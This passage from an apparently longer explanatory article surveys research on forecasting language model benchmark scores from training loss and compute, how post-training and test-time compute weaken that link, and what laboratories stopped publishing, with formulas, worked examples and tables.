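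Besides their three large models, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller ones, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. All 28 scored close to chance on the four difficult datasets, so their results alone gave no reason to expect improvement at a loss of 2.2 or at any other value. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Results on the others included sudden rises, but also reversals, noise and flat lines.

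Chance in training adds another difficulty. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than those in training and one that mostly could not. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore find a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that some abilities appear abruptly at random points during training, though earlier on average in larger models. For such abilities, a forecaster could at best give the probability that a model of a certain size will have them by the end of training.

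## Predicting task scores from loss, 2022 to 2026

A developer who can forecast a planned model's loss still has to convert that loss into a score that other people understand. Finnveden tried this in 2020 using the published results of eight GPT-3 models. By 2024, several teams were doing it with models they had trained themselves, so they could measure the loss at every point and check the forecast against a larger model.

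### Two curves in a chain

The usual method has two steps. The first fits a power law to the loss of small models and extends it to the planned one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but L is often the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. Some teams use compute alone in place of N and D, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The second step fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, from loss to accuracy:

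accuracy(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, b + a is the highest attainable score, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. The forecast comes from putting the loss predicted by the first formula into the second.

Any error in the predicted loss passes through the S-curve, which can shrink or enlarge it. Near L₀ the slope is ak/4, so an error of ΔL in the loss changes the accuracy by about (ak/4) × ΔL. For example, suppose a four-option test has b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.80. The largest small model scores 42% with a loss of 0.95, of which 0.45 is irreducible. The other 0.50 falls with compute to the power −0.08, but noisy runs have led the developer to estimate −0.10. For a model with 100 times the compute, the developer predicts a loss of 0.765 and an accuracy of 67.6%. The model actually has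 a loss of 0.796 and an accuracy of 63.1%, so the predicted loss was about 4% too low and the predicted accuracy about 7% too high.

At a loss of 1.3, where models do little better than guessing, the same error in the loss would change the score by less than half a point. An error in the loss therefore matters most where the score is rising fastest, usually the part of the curve a forecaster most wants to know about. The S-curve itself can also be wrong. If all the small models score near chance, their results barely constrain L₀ or k.

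### Forecasts from small training runs

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They over-trained many of them, meaning that they used more than about 20 tokens per parameter. To include such models in the first step, they assumed that α = β and rewrote Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

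L(C, M) = E + (pM^η + qM^−η) × C^−η,

where η = α/2, and p and q are constants. Changing M raises or lowers the curve but leaves the exponent alone, so a developer can measure the exponent on cheap runs and use it for over-trained ones. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens from experiments that took 300 times less compute.

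For the second step they used an exponential in place of the S-curve:

average error = ε − c × e^(−γL),

where ε, c and γ are fitted constants. This is close to the lower part of an S-curve, since 1/(1 + e^x) is nearly e^(−x) when x is large. It suits weak models but doesn't include the levelling off near a perfect score. With it, they predicted the error of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over 17 tasks, to within one percentage point from experiments that took 20 times less compute. Fitting this step took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor, against 100 hours for the loss alone, because it needed a larger model.

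The 17 tasks were the easier ones to forecast, because Gadre and colleagues had started with 46 and kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten points. They also warned that individual tasks could be hard to predict even when the average was not.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes forecasting accuracy on a single benchmark in two steps, first relating compute to the loss on correct answers, then relating that loss to accuracy with an S-curve. The published example is ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. To extend the S-curve beyond its small test runs, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute but also a different data mix and tokenizer. The forecast therefore assumed that models with equal loss on the answers have equal accuracy, whatever they were trained on.

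Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, avoided that assumption by training every model on the same data mix. They built a "ladder" of models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size for four different lengths. Together, the 16 runs took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models whose task scores they were meant to predict. One of these had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion.

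They predicted both models' accuracy to within two points on four of eight tasks: MMLU, the everyday-physics test PIQA, and HellaSwag and Social IQa, which test common sense about events and people. The average error over all eight was about four points. They had left out two other tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the results were noisier, but they reported errors on them for the smaller model. The table gives that model's errors as percentages of the true value. The middle column shows the S-curve's error when given the model's actual loss.

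| Task | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

The errors from the two steps reinforced each other on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on BoolQ and Winogrande, where the final forecast made the method look more accurate than it was. Evaluations of two-step forecasts should therefore check each step separately.

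Bhagia and colleagues found that the S-curve tended to predict accuracy badly on tasks whose loss fluctuated a lot between the last few saved copies of the largest ladder model (a correlation of 0.82). A developer can measure this fluctuation before training the large model.

The method also depends on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues took the option with the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer. The more familiar format lists the options and asks for a letter, but models can't answer this way until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder models are of little use for predicting scores in that format.

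### Using other people's models

Few researchers can afford a ladder of their own. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that others had already released. These do not share a single curve against compute, because some developers get much more out of the same amount. Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by putting a short list of abilities, S, between compute and scores:

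S = θ × log C + ν,

ln(error / (1 − error)) = β · S + α.

The constants θ and ν have their own values for each family of models, such as the family formed by the three sizes of Llama 2, and describe how efficiently the family's developer converts compute into ability. The constants α and β depend on the task and are the same for every family.

Ruan and colleagues measured S with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. Among 77 models from 21 families, three such sums accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly an overall average, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family, the first sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Indices that combine many benchmarks into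 one score rely on the same regularity.

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of the other 30. On four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the scores followed smooth sigmoid curves, and S predicted them much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which is unusually good evidence because most curves in this field are fitted after the results are known.

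They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks using only much weaker models, and scores on HumanEval carried a lot of weight in the prediction. The result shows that agent scores in 2024 rose along with ordinary test scores. But the prediction required GPT-4's own results on MMLU, HumanEval and other ordinary tests, so OpenAI could not have made it before training GPT-4. To predict agent scores before training, a developer would also need the line relating compute to S, which requires smaller models from the same family.

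### Equal loss, unequal scores

Evidence against using loss in this way appeared before most of these forecasts. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated simplified text from known probabilities so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to almost that level. Their models had up to 730 million parameters and filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

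Liu and colleagues found three ways in which models with practically the same loss differed on tasks. Task accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Models trained with an extra objective designed to worsen their task performance did worse, although their loss was no higher. The researchers traced these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters shift slightly. Ordinary training favors flatter solutions, and the flatter models did better on the tasks.

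Models at the lowest possible loss all give the same probabilities, so they would get the same score on any test scored directly from those probabilities. Liu and colleagues found differences because they trained the models further on each task, or trained a small classifier on the models' internal representations. Their result is most relevant to developers who plan to train a model further. It is weaker evidence against forecasts like those of Gadre and colleagues, who tested models without further training, at losses well above the minimum.

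Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a problem that affects models tested as they are. They followed individual multiple-choice questions through the calculation that turns loss into accuracy, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct option.
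2. Convert it into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options listed.
4. Count the answer as right if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, the study measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the third step, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the fourth step lowered that share further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy didn't restore the lost correlation.

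Wrong options make task scores hard to predict from the loss on the correct option alone. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of the wrong one from 0.01 to 0.06. The loss on the correct option falls from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the correct option's share of the two options' combined probability falls from 67% to 40%, so the larger model gets wrong a question that the smaller one gets right.

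The two-step method can still work, because changes on single questions can average out over a large test. Bhagia and colleagues tried a task loss that took wrong options into account, and for their smaller model the prediction error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. This loss reduced the error on some other tasks, such as ARC-Easy, but they still recommended the simpler one. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is a good explanation of why single questions and small tests are hard to forecast, but a weaker one for tests with thousands of questions.

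Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, using the full set of tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected their 17. Their test was strict, requiring scores to fit a straight line closely after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. They classed S-shaped rises as irregular because such curves are difficult to extrapolate from the flat part, so a task can fail the test and still depend strongly on loss.

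Their other results, which compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, are harder to dismiss. When they measured loss on held-out C4 text, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better because they reached higher scores despite higher loss. On CoQA, a conversational reading test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better. No choice of text is obviously right when the models were trained on different sources.

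Small changes in an experiment could alter the trend too. On CommonsenseQA, Gadre and colleagues' models got better and then worse as the loss fell, while models from another study improved steadily. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, the other study showed no trend, but its models had losses so close together that a trend would have been hard to see.

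### Skipping the loss

A task loss needs a fixed set of answers, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out. That rules it out for programming tasks. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this problem by relating scores directly to compute, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. They applied the approach to twelve benchmarks, including HumanEval, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero, much as Finnveden had. They then fitted the score Q with the same power law as for HumanEval:

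−ln Q = A / C^α.

The formula also describes an S-curve, although it has only two fitted constants. Written as Q = e^(−A/C^α), it gives a Q near zero at small C and approaching 1 at large C. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is steepest where A/C^α = 1, which gives a Q of 1/e, or about 37%. The logistic curve is steepest halfway up, so the two formulas give different predictions of when progress on a test will begin to slow.

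On Krajewski and colleagues' own data, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-step method with an S-curve and 6.7% with a straight line. They blamed the two-step errors on the second step amplifying mistakes from the first. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite in their ladder experiments, where predicting accuracy from model size and data in a single step gave an average error of more than 30 points.

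The two teams worked on very different problems. Krajewski and colleagues predicted runs with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. They fitted only runs that beat chance by at least five points, and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. By the 6ND rule, the ladder's target models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest run, and its ratio of tokens to parameters varied. The single-step formulas may also have differed. So the direct method is a good choice for short extrapolations from models that can already do the task, but its advantage in longer ones is unproven. Krajewski and colleagues say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

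Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formulas with a small neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They argue that averaging the loss discards useful information, because two models with the same average can predict very different tokens well. They also doubt that any one formula can describe scores that rise on some tasks, level off on others and decline on others. Their network takes a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the model's scores for the rest of the run.

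Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 public training runs and tested it on others. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve that predicts accuracy from average loss. They gave the S-curve the true future loss, so all of its error came from the second step, converting loss to accuracy. An actual forecast would also have to predict the loss, and errors in that prediction would make the S-curve's results worse.

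Much of the network's advantage probably comes from seeing the early scores. A version given those scores but no loss data beat the S-curve on nine of the ten main benchmarks. On eight of the ten, it also beat a version given both the scores and the average loss. This is fairly strong evidence that a single average adds little once a run's own scores are available. The network needs a run that is already one-fifth complete, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue training but can't replace a forecast made before the run begins.

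Other researchers have estimated the score attainable with a given compute budget, rather than the score a particular model will get. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, nearly all of them post-trained. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pre-training compute, so only 2% of models should score higher. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

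Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same amount of compute yielded higher scores over time.

These checks covered only levels of compute found in both periods. They show that a curve can stay valid for several months, but not that it extends to larger models. The curves also improved only modestly on a flat line that ignored compute. The share of models below the S-curve differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the flat line.

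### When the training data stay the same

Differences in training data account for much of the conflict between these results. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and found that the two followed

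L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task,

where the E terms are the irreducible losses and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the training at a time. Different data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the same collection moved it slightly. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. Neither did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network, and a new tokenizer usually made only a minor difference.

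So two models trained on the same data to the same loss should have about the same task loss, however they were built. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured only loss on the tasks, so it is unclear whether such models would also get the same score. One of their Mamba models followed the curve on ARC-Challenge but never beat chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, go further and state that capabilities depend only on pre-training loss when the data are fixed. They rely mainly on Mayilvahanan and colleagues for this, but they also checked it themselves by training two versions of the transformer that differed in where they rescale the signals passing between layers. Accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both versions on several tests easy enough for small models.

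Other experiments also found that accuracy tracks loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on either repeated text or paraphrases of it. On each benchmark, the accuracy of all the models followed a single curve against loss. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a study of multilingual training, reports correlations between loss and accuracy of −0.91 to −0.997 on six English tasks. Most of this evidence comes from small models and easy tests. The best support at a larger scale is still Du and colleagues' finding that models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters got about the same scores at the same loss.

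The second step works only if the data stay the same, whereas the first depends more on the training recipe. In the 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each model size. No power law was visible in the loss with 4 or 16 combinations, but one fit accurately with 256. Even then, curves fitted to independent sets of runs agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, mainly because each set implied a different irreducible loss. A developer who tunes small models carelessly can therefore get a bad score forecast even if models with equal loss are equally able.

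Forecasting an average over many tasks reduces the error, because independent errors partly cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each have an independent error of about four points, the error in their average is about one point. An error in the predicted loss does not cancel, because it affects all 17 forecasts. An accurate forecast of the average also doesn't help someone concerned with one particular ability, since the task that tests it may be one of the irregular ones.

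Loss is thus an adequate substitute for task scores when a laboratory compares two properly tuned network designs on the same data mix and cares about average performance on tasks its small models can already do to some extent. It is a poor way to choose training data or to compare models from different companies, which rarely share their data. Lourie and colleagues accept that this limits their own method, because when the data change, the loss in small experiments does not reliably track ability and the task scores do not reliably extrapolate.

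## How post-training and test-time compute weakened the link to loss, 2022 to 2026

Forecasts of task scores from loss worked best for models trained only on next-token prediction. Most models that people use have also been through post-training, which rewards answers that people like or that pass a check. A model can get better at producing such answers while getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

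### The smaller model that raters preferred

OpenAI's clearest early example was InstructGPT, a series of models based on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built it in three steps. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these by ordinary next-token prediction. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. It gives each answer a score r, such that

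P(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A lead of one point means that a rater would choose that answer 73% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers with a high value of

r − β × ln(P_new / P_old),

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities the model gave the answer before this step and gives it now. The second term, whose strength β sets, penalizes the model for drifting too far in pursuit of a high score.

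Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 2.33 nats for the smaller size and 1.60 for the larger, so judging by loss, GPT-3 should have won easily. At equal size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Training the largest InstructGPT added 60 petaflop-days to the 3,640 used for GPT-3, an increase of 1.6%, so the improvement would appear as an almost vertical jump on a graph of performance against training compute.

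Loss and human ratings also diverged during the first step. After one pass through the contractors' answers, the loss on held-out answers began to rise, which is normally a reason to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept improving. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between sizes, because the held-out text was exactly the kind of answer the model was supposed to write.

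Reinforcement learning lowered the models' scores on some older tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and translation from French to English. Mixing some next-token training back in reversed much of the decline, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on these three tests. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that such tests reflected what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their models' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

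Human preference is an awkward measure for a scaling study. A preference rate depends on the model used for comparison, so InstructGPT's 85% would be lower against a better model, and comparing models across years requires a common baseline. The contractors also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

### Worse predictions of human text

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained on human feedback to measure how that training affects perplexity. The base models predicted the text better on all nine collections tested, which included web pages, research papers, news and conversations with chat assistants. The chat result is surprising because those conversations are closest to what the feedback-trained versions had learned to write. The base models stayed ahead even after the researchers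 trained all the models further on each collection.

The models trained on feedback concentrated their probability on a few ways of answering. When they continued their own text, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60.

To see why this raises the loss, suppose people begin a certain kind of letter in four equally common ways. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats on the choice. A model that gives one opening 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an average loss of 3.46 nats because it strongly favors one opening, yet its letters may be just as good.

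Li, Shi and colleagues suspect that the trade-off is fundamental. They argue that a model must be able to predict what it will do later to write a long, coherent answer, whereas a good predictor of human text must preserve all the uncertainty in what people might write. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only two families of base models and one general approach to post-training. Even if they are wrong, the finished product's loss on human text is a poor guide to its usefulness, though developers can still use loss to judge a base model.

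### When the pass rate is the training signal

Human raters are slow and disagree with one another, so developers increasingly used tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training raises the pass rate directly, just as next-token training lowers the loss.

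In a common version of the method, each attempt gets credit equal to its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model therefore needs some initial ability to solve the problems, which is one reason the quality of the base model still matters.

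Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling curve for this stage. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, set 1,000 problems aside, and measured the average pass rate on those over 16 attempts each. The pass rate R after C GPU-hours of training followed an S-curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

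R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A model with R₀ = 30%, A = 60%, B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours reaches 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 4,000 and 58% after 8,000. Doubling the compute again to 16,000 GPU-hours adds only 1.3 points.

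The fitted ceiling, A, depended on the training recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate, so a developer who compared the two settings in short runs would have picked the worse one. Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

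Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the predictions, and three repeated runs of the recipe suggested an error of about 0.02 in A. These forecasts were good but short-range, extending a run already under way to two to three times the compute it had used. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's pass rates from models with a thousandth of its compute. An S-curve is also easier to extend once it has begun to flatten.

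The formula holds the model and the training problems fixed, so it can't predict what a bigger base model would achieve. In the experiments, the larger model beat the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. A rising pass rate on problems like those in training also doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere, just as a lower loss doesn't guarantee better task scores. In runs with small training batches, scores on outside tests stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving.

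### Thinking longer and trying again

A trained model can also do better by using more compute on each task. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. *o1 a technical primer* says that the earlier scaling laws described how predictions improve with training compute, while the new ones describe how decisions improve with compute at the time of use.

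In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had studied an even simpler way to use more compute at test time, which is to sample many independent answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported faults in real software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per fault. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one worked for 56% of the faults, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed in a single attempt.

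They borrowed the formula OpenAI had used for GPT-4 and put the number of attempts k in place of training compute:

ln(coverage) ≈ a × k^b,

where coverage is their name for pass@k, and a and b are negative here. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has b ≈ −0.21 and gives 27% for five attempts. The measured figure was 29.6%. The fit varied across tasks, and Brown, Juravsky and colleagues call these laws less exact than those for training.

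As with Codex, extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out a correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems without automatic tests, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. More samples also don't help a model with no relevant ability. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the eight Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts.

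### A curve of score against spending

By 2026, the models under test could work on one task for millions of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helped. The study, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. The models could submit many answers in one run, and when the text grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

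The score at a budget of t tokens is the average over n runs:

S(t) = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t],

where sᵢ is the best score in run i, κᵢ is the number of tokens used when the model first reached it, and the bracket equals 1 if that happened within the budget and 0 if not. The table shows the average gain from extending each benchmark's usual limit. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the limit, as if the score rose steadily with the logarithm of tokens.

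| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
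| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's limit rose by only about a third, which may explain its small apparent gain, and all six models were still improving at the new limit. HealthBench, by contrast, was flat. The FrontierMath figure is based on just 12 problems and differed greatly between models.

By definition, S(t) can never fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by only the first or last answer, which lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. The curves are therefore optimistic for someone who can't check the answers.

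Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets, mainly because they solved tasks that older models couldn't and succeeded more often on the rest. They did not consistently need fewer tokens. Tests with a small, fixed token budget can therefore understate progress, increasingly so as models get better at using longer runs.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examines single tasks to explain why average success tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget. On any one task, success follows an S-curve, rising from unlikely to likely over a fairly narrow range of budgets. Averaging many such curves can produce a straight line. For example, if the tasks in a test need between 10,000 and 100 million tokens, spread evenly on a log scale, each tenfold increase in the budget makes success likely on another quarter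 of them. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the test's designers chose.

The narrow range also explains why one long run differs from many short ones. If a task usually takes about a million tokens, ten runs of 100,000 tokens will probably all fail, while one run with the same total number of tokens would probably succeed. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the largest budget ten ways raised average success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath after the split.

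Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using only 20 runs, each stopped at a million tokens. The full test allowed five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks, for a total of up to 27 billion tokens, compared with 20 million for the smaller test. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so small tests can rank models but don't show what the best one will be able to do.

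### When the ranking depends on the budget

A score is one point on a curve of score against spending, and two models' curves can cross. For example, a test might have 100 tasks with automatic checking. A cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, but no chance of solving the other 50. An expensive model costs $1 per attempt and has a 40% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks.

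| Budget per task | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 15% | 0% (no attempt affordable) |
| $1 | 49% | 40% |
| $2 | 50% | 64% |
| $5 | 50% | 92% |

The expensive model wins by 40% to 15% when each model gets one attempt. The cheap model wins when each gets a dollar to spend, but it loses again from two dollars upward. All of these rankings are correct, but a report that gave only one would mislead some readers.

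The crossing happens because the cheap model can't do half the tasks at all. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) considers the simpler case in which every attempt has the same chance of success p and the same cost c. Spending $C then buys C/c attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^(C/c). The best method at any budget is the one with the highest value of

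−ln(1 − p) / c.

On the 50 tasks the cheap model can do, it scores 3.6 by this formula and the expensive model scores 0.5. The comparison is valid for those tasks, but a buyer with $5 per task who applied it to the whole test would choose the wrong model.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that models ranked differently on SWE-bench Lite when compared by cost instead of at an equal number of attempts. With one attempt per issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% of the issues for a total of $51, and GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. DeepSeek's model fixed far fewer than either with one attempt, but with five attempts per issue it fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80.

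It also matters whether a study measures test-time compute in tokens or in time. *DecompGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing algorithms, records both and uses time to separate equally successful models. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between time and tokens was only 0.47, so a model that uses few tokens may still be slow.

Higher spending per task also makes it harder to tell where progress came from. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which cost more. The difference matters because a developer can spread the cost of training over all later use, but test-time compute adds a cost to every task. If most progress came from spending ever more on the same tasks, the models would eventually become too expensive to use. Redwood Research thinks most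 recent progress probably did not come from this. Testing that requires varying the budget on a fixed task, or comparing the spending with what it would cost to have a person do the same task.

### What laboratories stopped publishing

Leading laboratories stopped publishing loss and model size at different times. OpenAI gave both for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepMind did so for Gopher in 2021 and Chinchilla in 2022. Google published the size of PaLM in April 2022 but not its loss. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and gave loss only on OpenAI's own code, so outsiders could not use it to compare models. Meta still published the sizes of its Llama 3 models in 2024.

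To compute loss, an outsider needs the probability a model gives to each token of a chosen text. Outsiders can get these probabilities from models with downloadable weights, which is how Li, Shi and colleagues could compare models before and after post-training. If a model returns only its answers, an outsider can still set tasks and record the score, the price and the time taken, but token counts may not be comparable. *DecompGym* left Gemini 3.8 Flash out of its token comparison because the tool that ran it reported no equivalent total.

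Published scores often lack the information needed to place them on a spending curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including laboratories' own reports, research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no cost limit. Limits also change while a benchmark's name stays the same. Epoch AI ran FrontierMath with a limit of 100,000 tokens in early 2025 and one million by November, so a graph of scores over that year would reflect both better models and a tenfold higher token limit.

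## Success rates of agents on real work, 2023 to 2026

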